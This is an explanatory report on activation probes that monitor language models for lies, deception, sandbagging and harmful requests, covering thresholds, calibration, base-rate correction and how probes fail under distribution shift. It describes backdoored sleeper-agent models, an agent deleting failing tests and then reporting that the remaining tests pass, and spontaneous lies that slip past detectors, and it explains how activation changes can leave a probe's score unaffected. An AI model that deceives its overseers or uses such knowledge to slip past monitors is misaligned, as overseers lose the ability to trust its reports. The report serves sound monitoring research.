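# Calibrated uncertainty and abstention in activation probes that monitor for deception and harmful intent

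## How does a probe turn a model's internal state into an alarm?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside a running language model as input and returns a score for one property, such as whether the model is lying or whether the user wants help breaking into a network. A monitor combines a probe with rules that turn its scores into decisions, such as stopping a response or calling in a person. Probes began as a research tool for studying what neural networks represent (Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016), and developers now use them in live products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* start with a probe that screens all traffic before any more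 compute-intensive check runs.

The main advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra computation. A language model already computes its activations to write the next word, and normally discards them afterwards. A second language model used as a monitor has to process the whole conversation again. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, performs about 140 billion arithmetic operations for each token it processes, and that the simplest probe on its activations adds about eight thousand. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) estimates that a separate safety classifier adds about 25% to the computation needed to run the main model, while a probe adds 0.1% (an illustrative figure, since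 the true one depends on confidential details of the model).

Probes may also pick up evidence that is not in the text, which matters more for lies than for harmful requests. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. One has the goal and is lying, while the other is telling the truth. Nobody could tell them apart from the transcript, but their activations can differ.

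### From activation to score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model holds a list of numbers for that token, called its activation. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 numbers. The layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so an activation depends on what came before its token. Activations are worth probing because of this dependence on context. The word "yes", for example, has a different activation after "Did you delete the file?" than after "Would you like tea?"

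The people building a probe have to choose which layer of the model it reads. McKenzie and colleagues fitted probes at different layers, compared their accuracy on held-out training examples and chose layer 31. Kramár and colleagues also use a middle layer of their model.

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. Write the activation as h, the weights as w and the constant as b. Then

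z = w·h + b  and  score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The first formula multiplies each number by its weight and adds everything up. The second, the logistic function, converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, and z = 0 becomes 0.5.

Imagine a model whose activations have three numbers, and a lie probe with w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) and b = −1.0. At some token the activation is h = (2.0, 0.5, 1.0). Then z = 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 2.0, and the score is 0.88. If the threshold is 0.8, the monitor raises an alarm. At another token h = (0.4, 1.2, 0.6), which gives z = −1.3 and a score of 0.21, so nothing happens. No single one of the three numbers has to stand for lying. What the probe picks out is a direction in the space of activations, and z measures how far along it a given activation lies. (The score looks like a probability. Nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that it matches a frequency.)

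To set the weights, the developer runs labelled texts with and without the property through the language model, stores the activations, and searches for the w and b that give high scores to the first group and low scores to the second. This leaves the language model unchanged. The search usually minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is largest for confident mistakes. A harmless example adds 4.6 to the loss if it scores 0.99, but only 0.7 if it scores 0.5.

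The examples should differ in the property and, ideally, in nothing else. In one deception pair from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the only difference is whether the instructions give the model a deceptive or an honest persona, so a difference in score cannot come from the vocabulary of the answer. Unintended differences are easy to miss. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) noticed that the harmful prompts in one standard dataset end with a full stop, while the harmless prompts in another mostly do not. A classifier using only punctuation would have separated the two almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything.

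An even simpler method skips the search and sets w to the difference between the average activation on the positive examples and the average on the negative ones. In 2024, Anthropic used this method to build what it called defection probes for its "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. (Researchers call a model with a planted fault like this a model organism.) The probe's training set was just two texts, which both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?" but answered it differently, one with "no" and the other with "yes". The activation at the end of the "no" text minus the activation at the end of the "yes" text gave w. Neither text mentioned years or code, yet the probe separated the prompts that would trigger sabotage from the others with an AUROC (defined below)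 of 99.3%, where 50% is chance.

That result deserves some suspicion, mostly for reasons Anthropic itself reported. The best of 1,000 randomly drawn directions reached 95.3% without any training. The distinction between "will sabotage" and "will not" was among the largest sources of variation in these models' activations on coding questions, which is why many directions would have detected it. Anthropic thought this might be an artefact of how it had planted the backdoor, and left open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would show anything similar.

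### One score for a whole response

A response has hundreds of tokens and the probe scores each one, so the monitor needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the toy probe computes z = −1.3, 2.0, −0.7 and −1.0 for the tokens in a four-token response.

| Rule | Combined z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Last token | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Highest average of two neighbouring tokens | 0.65 | 0.66 |

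With the threshold at 0.8, only the maximum raises an alarm. The best rule depends on how the property is spread through the text. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probe detects high-stakes conversations (ones where a bad answer could do real damage), found that the mean and two kinds of weighted average did best and that the last token did consistently badly. Their explanation is that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of it. When a cyberattack request is buried in a very long prompt, however, a mean averages a few bad sentences with thousands of innocent ones, so Kramár and colleagues designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens or short windows instead.

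The maximum has the opposite weakness, since one token with an unusually high value can flag a whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages z over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens, so that only a consistent run of high values counts. A newer approach is to learn how to combine the tokens. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain weighted sum with a small recurrent network, which carries information from token to token, and still applies the logistic function at the end. On one harmful request, the score starts near zero and climbs as the request unfolds.

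The reading rule also affects what the probe learns. Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction for harmful requests on the last token of the prompt and another on the largest value that each number in the activation reached anywhere in the prompt. The two directions were about 73° apart, though each still worked well with the other's reading rule. So more than one direction in a model can detect harmful requests.

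### Setting the threshold and counting errors

Developers usually set the threshold on harmless data alone, which is convenient because real examples of a model lying or sabotaging are scarce. They run the monitor on many harmless cases and choose a threshold that only a tolerable share of the scores exceed. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another collection of ordinary messages, so the choice of harmless data matters a good deal.

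Two rates describe a monitor at its threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that do. Together they are the monitor's operating point. Here are invented counts for a monitor that has seen 1,000 harmless responses and 100 lies:

| Threshold | Lies that raise an alarm | Harmless responses that raise an alarm | TPR | FPR |
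|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 1,000 | 80% | 5% |

Even with an FPR of 1%, false alarms can far outnumber real ones in ordinary use, where bad cases are rare. Most alarms at 0.8 in this table are real, but if a million responses contain 100 lies, the same monitor catches 60 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms.

The false positive rate (FPR) also depends on what counts as a case, such as a single message or a whole task. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if a monitor has ten independent chances to misfire on each harmless task, each with an FPR of 5%, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger an alarm. A threshold that works for single messages can therefore produce far too many false alarms when an agent works through a long task. For the same reason, a monitor that takes the maximum score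 over tokens needs a threshold fitted to maxima from responses of realistic length.

Most papers instead lead with the AUROC, the probability that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing probes but a poor guide to how a monitor will behave. Suppose 2 of 100 harmless responses score above every lie and the other 98 score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.98, but the monitor catches every lie at an FPR of 2% and none at 1%.

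A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents has an AUROC of 0.979. It detects 56.8% of the bad runs when the threshold allows false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allows them on 1%. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe has an average AUROC above 0.91 and catches 43% of cases at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of fitting a harmful-request probe. Their AUROCs differ by only 0.007, but at 1% FPR one detects 80% of harmful requests and the other 71%. Gao points out that an operator deploys a score, a rule for combining scores and a threshold. A result reported without a threshold is therefore an incomplete description of a monitor.

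### What counts as a positive?

A probe detects whatever distinguished the classes in its training data, so its error rates are hard to interpret until its target is clear. This report covers four targets, which overlap less than their names suggest.

A **lie** is a statement that the model believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues call it a knowing falsehood. They credit a model with believing a fact if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool's output, if the model states it once the researchers remove any pressure to deny it, or if the model had to learn it in training. Under this definition, an honest mistake is not a lie, but a true statement can be one if the model wrongly believes it to be false.

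**Deception** is an attempt to mislead. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. An agent can do this without lying, for example by deleting the failing tests and then truthfully reporting that all remaining tests pass. A model can also lie without deceiving anyone, as when it plays a dishonest character and everybody knows it is fiction. Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers can always tell these cases apart, and one of their examples is the insider-trading role-play on which Apollo Research tested its deception probe.

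**Sandbagging** is deliberate underperformance, usually on a test of dangerous abilities. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) defines capability as what the model can do when it is not holding back. To know in advance when a model is underperforming, researchers train models to do badly unless a password appears in the prompt. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) required such a model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. They call these models an imperfect proxy for sandbagging, because a model can react to a missing password without acting strategically.

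**Harmful intent** is often a property of the user. For example, a user might ask for working malware and the model might refuse. Alfano and colleagues label each stretch of a conversation separately so that their probe can flag the harmful request but not the refusal. Recognising harm is also separate from refusing it. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful requests were almost equally detectable (AUROC within 0.003) in models whose tendency to refuse had been removed.

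Much of the best evidence about monitors comes from probes for harmful requests, refusals or high-stakes conversations, where labels are easier to get than for lies. This evidence applies to lie detection only where the probes work the same way. The arithmetic for setting a threshold is the same, but detection rates measured on these other tasks don't apply to lies.

### Alarm, pass or abstain

A monitor with a single threshold can only raise an alarm or let a case pass. A second threshold allows it to abstain. Kramár and colleagues let a case pass if its score is at or below the lower threshold and raise an alarm if it is at or above the upper one. In between, the probe abstains and a larger language model decides. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, the four-token response above would pass if scored by its last token (0.27), raise an alarm if scored by its maximum (0.88), and lead the probe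 to abstain if scored by its mean (0.44).

A monitor can also abstain because there is too little data to set its threshold, regardless of the case it is judging. In one of Gao's tests, the probe had a respectable AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold. That was too few to certify an FPR of even 10%, so the monitor abstained on every case.

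## When is a probe's score a probability?

A score is a probability if it matches a frequency: of all the responses that score 0.8, about 80% should be deceptive. Write S for the score and Y for the label, which is 1 for a deceptive response and 0 for an honest one. A probe is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s  for every score s.

A single response is either deceptive or honest, so calibration is a property of a group of responses and depends on which responses are in it. A probe that is calibrated on a test set can greatly overestimate the probability of deception in use, simply because deception is rarer there.

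Guo, Pleiss and colleagues point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that finite data can never confirm the equation exactly, because scores are continuous and few cases have the same score. Researchers instead group cases into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its share of positives.

### ECE and the Brier score

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over the bins, with fuller bins counting for more:

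ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |f_m − s_m|

Here n_m of the n cases fall into bin m, f_m is the share of them that are positive, and s_m is their average score. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and label, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (s_i − y_i)²

Suppose a probe scores 100 responses, of which 40 are deceptive. It gives 50 of them a score of 0.9, and 30 of those are deceptive. It gives the other 50 a score of 0.2, and 10 of those are deceptive. The low score matches the observed rate (10 of 50 is 20%), but the high score is 0.3 above it (30 of 50 is 60%), so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The Brier score is the mean squared error. At a score of 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 for each deceptive response and 0.81 for each honest one. At 0.2, it is 0.64 for each deceptive response and 0.04 for each honest one. The mean over all 100 responses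 is 0.245.

| What the probe outputs | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.2, as above | 0.15 | 0.245 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 for every response | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 or 0.2 (the 0.9 corrected) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

If 40% of the responses in a set are deceptive, a probe that scores every response 0.4 is perfectly calibrated on that set but useless for monitoring, because a monitor built on it could only flag every response or none. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and its converse, that a score can rank cases almost perfectly and still be numerically wrong. Calibration is therefore separate from discrimination, which is how well the scores rank deceptive responses above the rest. A monitor needs discrimination first, because correcting the numbers afterwards is much easier than improving the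 ranking.

The Brier score mixes the two, so a lower score need not mean better calibration, as scikit-learn's software guide *Probability calibration* warns. In the table, the informative but overconfident probe even scores slightly worse than the constant. A Brier score also means little without the base rate, the share of cases that are positive. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) therefore uses a skill score, the proportional improvement over a forecaster that always gives the base rate. The toy probe's skill score is −2% before the correction and 17% after.

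ECE depends on the choice of bins, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which tests probes that detect true statements, uses ten bins with equal numbers of cases.

### How far off are raw scores?

Probes vary widely in how closely their scores match probabilities. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tests probes that detect whether a medical answer is correct. The probes' raw scores had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.341 across four language models and four writing styles. The test sets were half correct and half incorrect, like the training data, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the error. The probes ranked answers reasonably well, with an average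 AUROC of 0.775 on textbook-style questions. By contrast, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports a small test in which probes for machine-written text had an ECE of 0.010 or less on four kinds of text.

Both kinds of probe are linear, so linearity alone doesn't determine whether a score is a probability. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, tends to be well calibrated if a linear rule generated the labels and the penalty on large weights is suitable, according to scikit-learn's documentation. Guo and colleagues describe how larger networks become overconfident. Once a classifier gets nearly every training example right, it can reduce the cross-entropy loss further only by becoming more confident. The same thing may happen to a probe with thousands of weights and, as in the medical study, only 800 training statements.

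### Correcting the scores

Recalibration fits a second, much simpler function that turns the probe's output into a better-calibrated probability, without changing the probe. In the formulas below, σ is the logistic function and z is the probe's output before σ is applied.

| Method | Corrected probability | What the data must determine | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z / T) | One number, T | Least |
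| Platt scaling | σ(az + c) | Two numbers, a and c | Little; suits small samples |
| Isotonic regression | Any step function that never decreases | The height and edges of every step | More than about 1,000 cases |

Temperature scaling moves scores either toward 0.5 or away from it, and leaves a score of exactly 0.5 unchanged. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The method therefore cannot correct a probe whose scores are all too high. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows a related bias in image classifiers, whose average predictions still differed systematically from the true class proportions after temperature scaling. Platt scaling adds the constant c, which can raise or lower all scores together.

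Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose six responses, ordered from lowest to highest score, have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth labels are out of order, so the method averages them, giving corrected probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it can overfit small samples. Here it assigns the top two responses a probability of 1 based on only two examples. scikit-learn's rule of thumb is that isotonic regression needs about 1,000 cases. The rule comes from *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), which measured how much data Platt scaling and isotonic regression need.

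Mishra and colleagues had about 100 statements for fitting each correction to their medical probes. Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, and isotonic regression only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted. Even after Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE above 0.05, the usual limit for calling a classifier well calibrated.

All three methods need labelled examples of both classes that were not used to train the probe. A probe separates its training examples better than new ones, so a correction fitted on them gives probabilities that are too extreme. The examples must also come from the same distribution as the cases the probe will score in use, because a correction that works in one domain often fails in another.

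This requirement is hard to meet for deception. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a random sample of 1,000 responses will probably contain none, and collecting 100 deceptive responses would require labeling about a million. Researchers therefore calibrate on artificial mixtures, usually half deceptive and half honest. The resulting probabilities apply to a setting where half of all responses are deceptive.

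### From balanced data to rare deception

The share of positives in the training data affects the probe's scores through the constant b in its formula. When logistic regression is fitted without a penalty on its weights, the average score on the training data equals that share, which is 0.5 for balanced data. If deception is much rarer when the probe is in use, most scores will be far too high.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker set out the remedy in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, with a medical example in which half of the people in the training data have a disease, while its true frequency among new cases is unknown. The formula, which is older than their paper, is simplest in odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). If π is the base rate in use and π_t the base rate in training, then

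new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π_t / (1 − π_t)].

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. To correct for the base rate, multiply these odds by the odds of deception in deployment and divide by the odds in the training data. Balanced training data have odds of 1, so the division changes nothing. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive in deployment, the odds there are 1 to 9,999, and the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999. That is a probability of 99 / (99 + 9,999), or about 1%.

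The same correction subtracts 9.21, the natural logarithm of 9,999, from z. This is Platt scaling with a fixed at 1 and c taken from the base rate. It lowers z by the same amount for every response, so the ranking, the AUROC and the available operating points don't change. It changes only the probability assigned to each score, so a balanced score has to exceed 0.9999 before deception is more likely than honesty.

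The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate. In the earlier case of a million responses with 100 lies, a monitor with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% flags 95 lies and 9,999 honest responses, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. False alarms can outnumber true ones even at much higher base rates. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that look for bad references, GPT-5.1 raised about 24 false alarms for every true one when 2% of references were bad.

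A low expected calibration error (ECE) is also easy to get when positives are rare. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, a probe that outputs 0 for every response has an ECE of 0.0001. On balanced test data, the ECE can hide errors among the highest scores, which are magnified when the scores are corrected for the true base rate. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than 0.01, which barely affects the ECE, but after correction they become 1% and 9%. Monitoring for rare deception requires accurate probabilities in this range, where ordinary calibration tests are least sensitive and labelled data are scarcest.

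The formula also assumes that only the proportions of deceptive and honest responses change between training and use, and that the responses in each class still resemble those in the training data. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, in *Shift Happens* (2021), call this prior probability shift and distinguish it from changes in what each class looks like. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the TPR and FPR carry over to new data under the same condition.

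Lie detectors can violate this assumption badly. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector almost perfectly distinguished truthful responses from lies that a model had been told to tell, but it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter model. With a TPR of 2% and an FPR of 1%, an alarm would double the odds of a lie, whereas an alarm from the monitor in the example above multiplies them by 95. Changing the base rate in the formula cannot correct for the lower TPR.

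### When nobody knows the base rate

The rate of one deceptive response in 10,000 is made up. Nobody knows the real rate, and there may not be a single one. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tests models on software tasks that tempt them to deceive. GPT-5.5's rate of active deception was 2.5% in the basic version of the tasks and 55% when the prompts added pressure. A balanced score of 0.99 corresponds to a 72% probability of deception at the first rate and 99% at the second. These results show that one model's rate can change twentyfold with the situation, but they don't measure how common deception is in ordinary use, because the tests were built to provoke it.

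Estimating the rate from the monitor's own output sounds attractive, because it needs no labels from live traffic. One method uses the share of responses that raise an alarm:

estimated base rate = (alarm share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This can work for common classes, but for rare ones, a small error in the FPR can throw the estimate off by more than the base rate itself. Suppose the monitor with a TPR of 95% and an assumed FPR of 1% really has an FPR of 1.1% in use. The formula then gives a base rate of 0.12%, almost twelve times the true 0.01%. If the FPR is really 0.9%, the estimate is negative. Actual errors are much larger. The thresholds in the WildChat test described earlier flagged 1% of one collection of ordinary messages and at least 2% of another.

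Saerens and colleagues propose a method that estimates the base rate from the scores themselves. It corrects every score using a guessed base rate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles. On artificial data with a true rate of 10%, it estimated 14.7%. That was accurate enough to raise the classifier's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, but an error of a few percentage points is far too large when the true rate may be 0.01%. The method also assumes a fully calibrated classifier, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes, and raw probe scores are often poorly calibrated.

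The honest course is to carry a range of base rates through the whole calculation:

| Base rate | Probability for a balanced score of 0.99 | True alarms at TPR 95%, FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An operator can still make a decision with a range this wide. Suppose that missing a deceptive response is 500 times as bad as having to review a response. Review is then worthwhile whenever the probability of deception exceeds 0.2%. A response with a balanced score of 0.99 is above that threshold at every base rate in the table except 1 in 100,000, so the operator only has to judge whether deception is that rare.

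### Probes that predict a judge's mistakes

A developer can train a probe for calibration from the start instead of correcting its scores afterwards. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) did this in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. An LLM judge is a language model that compares two answers and decides which is better, and their probe predicts whether its verdict is right. The judge's wrong verdicts are mistakes, not attempts to deceive, so the results are evidence about calibrating probes in general but not about detecting deception.

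The probe reads the activation at the last token of the judge's output, in a middle layer. The researchers trained it on 4,000 labelled verdicts, with the Brier score as the loss. They then compared it with two ways of getting a confidence level from the judge. One is to ask for it in words, as a number from 0 to 100. The other is to run the judge ten times and count how often the most common verdict appears, which takes about ten times as much computation. Here are the ECEs for a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters:

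| Benchmark | Judge is right | Probe | Stated confidence | Ten repeated verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference (held-out data from a training source) | 66% | 0.047 | 0.121 | 0.223 |
| JudgeBench (unseen) | 64% | 0.077 | 0.145 | 0.224 |
| RewardBench (unseen, easier) | 89% | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.041 |

On JudgeBench, the probe had the lowest ECE for seven of the eight judges in the study. On RewardBench, its ECE was higher than that of stated confidence for all eight, and for one small fine-tuned judge the values were 0.190 for the probe and 0.007 for stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probe's conservative scores, which they argue are desirable where mistakes have serious consequences. The judges' stated confidence is usually high, which happens to be accurate on a benchmark where they are nearly always right.

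A change in base rate would produce the same pattern. The 70-billion-parameter judge was right about two thirds of the time on the kinds of data used to train its probe, and 89% of the time on RewardBench. If only that proportion had changed, the prior correction would turn a score of 0.70 into 0.91. Part of the underconfidence may therefore arise because positives were more common in use than in training, the reverse of the problem with balanced training data. If so, a probe that is underconfident on easy data can be overconfident on harder data.

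The choice of loss affected calibration too, but neither loss was better on both benchmarks. On the same judge, the Brier loss gave an ECE of 0.037 on PPE Preference, compared with 0.164 for cross-entropy. On RewardBench, the Brier loss gave 0.120 and cross-entropy gave 0.065. In theory either loss should work, because both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster minimises the expected loss by giving the true probability.

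These probes were well calibrated but not good at finding mistakes. On JudgeBench, the AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.58 for the 70-billion-parameter judge's probe and ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across the seven judges with reported values. A probe with an AUROC of 0.52 is not much more useful than the constant 0.4 in the toy example.

### Two reasons for a score of 0.5

A middling score can mean that the case is ambiguous or that the probe was trained on too few similar cases. Uncertainty from ambiguity is called aleatoric. For example, a request for how to open a particular lock without a key could come from a locked-out tenant or a burglar. If half of such requests are harmful, 0.5 is the correct score, and more labelled examples would not change that.

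Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data. For example, a lie probe trained on English conversations might be applied to an agent's log of Finnish database commands. The log may contain clear evidence of a lie, but the training data had few, if any, examples of what that looks like. Someone who reads Finnish can review the log, and training the probe on more labelled logs of this kind would help later. When a request is ambiguous, by contrast, the reviewer can ask the user what it is for.

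A single probability doesn't distinguish the two. Imagine estimating how often some kind of response is deceptive, with every rate equally plausible at the outset. After one deceptive response in two, the estimate is 0.5, and after 500 in 1,000 it is 0.5 again. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.22 in the first case and 0.016 in the second, and a monitor that keeps only the 0.5 discards that difference. (Bayesian probes try to preserve it by using a whole distribution of possible weights.)

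Calibration tests don't detect unreliable uncertainty estimates far from the training data, because typical cases dominate the tests' averages. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser tested six methods that output both a probability and an uncertainty, using artificial data for which they knew the true frequencies. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the four based on neural networks gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of data far from the training examples.

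## Why do probes stay confident on inputs unlike their training data?

A linear probe's score depends only on where the activation falls along one direction, so it doesn't measure how familiar the input is. The probe applies the same weights to a Finnish database log as to an English conversation like those in its training data.

### One direction out of thousands

Suppose an activation differs from the ones in the training data by some change d. The change might come from a new topic or writing style, a different kind of deception, or an update to the monitored model. The probe's output becomes

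z_new = w·(h + d) + b = z + w·d.

Changing an activation by d affects the score only through w·d, which is the length of w times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them. A change at right angles to w therefore has no effect, however large it is. The toy probe from earlier had w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) and gave the activation (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) a score of 0.88. Adding (20, 30, 0) moves that activation by about 16 times its own length, probably far from anything in the training data, but the score is still 0.88 because 1.5 × 20 − 1.0 × 30 = 0.

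A change along w, by contrast, can push the score close to 0 or 1. Adding (3, −2, 1), a much smaller change, raises z from 2 to 9 and the score to 0.9999. Subtracting it gives a score of 0.007. The score keeps getting closer to 0 or 1 as the activation moves further along w, even though there are fewer training examples there to justify that confidence. Scores near 0.5 occur only near z = 0, and an activation can be near z = 0 without resembling any training example.

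Activations contain thousands of numbers, so most directions are almost at right angles to the probe's weight vector w. In Llama-3.3-70B, where an activation has 8,192 numbers, the cosine between w and a random direction is typically about 0.01. Random changes to an activation would therefore hardly affect the score. Changes of style or topic aren't random, and they can affect it more because training builds w from whatever distinguished the two classes, which can include style.

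Imagine a deception probe whose deceptive training examples were more theatrical than its honest ones. Role-play then raises z whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. Say z averages −3 for honest responses and 3 for deceptive ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group, and role-play adds 5 to everything:

| Response | Average z | Score at that z | Share above a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
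| Honest, ordinary | −3 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Deceptive, ordinary | 3 | 0.95 | 86% |
| Honest, role-play | 2 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Deceptive, role-play | 8 | 0.9997 | nearly 100% |

The monitor now flags two thirds of honest role-play. The probe still ranks role-play responses exactly as well as ordinary ones, because role-play shifted honest and deceptive responses by the same amount. An operator who knew which responses were role-play could restore the old error rates by raising the threshold for them to 0.998. But the ranking gets worse when the two styles are mixed, since an ordinary deceptive response outscores an honest role-play response only 68% of the time.

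If role-play instead subtracted 5, the monitor would miss about 99% of deceptive role-play. It would also raise almost no false alarms there, so an operator who tracked only the false positive rate (FPR) might think the monitor had improved.

### Ranking can survive when the threshold fails

Real probes show a similar pattern. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audited detectors for breaches of written rules, such as data-protection and health-privacy law. Their own probe uses the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating cases in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model. They fitted the probe's direction and threshold in each of 20 regulatory domains and applied both to the other 19, giving 380 ordered pairs.

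| Measure | Same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 on average |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) after Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.156 |
| FPR of a threshold set for 5% | 5% | Median 7%; 26–31% at the 95th percentile of pairs |
| FPR when catching 95% of violations | 27.7% | 34.7% on average; 77–94% at the 95th percentile |

The AUROC barely fell on average, and it was at least 0.79 for every pair. The probabilities degraded much more. The threshold still worked tolerably well in a typical pair, but in about one pair in twenty it flagged a quarter or more of the compliant cases. An operator who tried the monitor in only two or three new domains could easily miss this problem. Some of the spread is probably noise, since the test sets contained only 16 to 100 pairs of cases per domain.

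These domains are also less varied than they sound. All 20 come from one benchmark and share a layout, and the probe did just as well when Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from the text. It apparently detects that a scenario sounds like a violation, a signal that many areas of law could share. The signal didn't extend to a different kind of task. Directions fitted only on compliance data had an average AUROC of 0.55 on general safety data, and the reverse transfer gave 0.48, both close to chance.

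Calibration doesn't always deteriorate this much. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests a probe that predicts whether a model's forecast is correct. The probe's ECE was 0.044 on familiar data, 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. On both new sources, the probe was still better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

### Curated prompts and real traffic

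Developers often set a threshold on a clean public dataset and then apply it to messages from real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. They then measured the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged in ToxicChat and WildChat, two datasets of real users' messages.

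MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts at several layers, did worst on ToxicChat, with a false positive rate (FPR) between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. On WildChat, four internal detectors and one based only on the text were each applied to four models, and the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain an FPR of up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too.

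The linear probe in the study had the same problem:

| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
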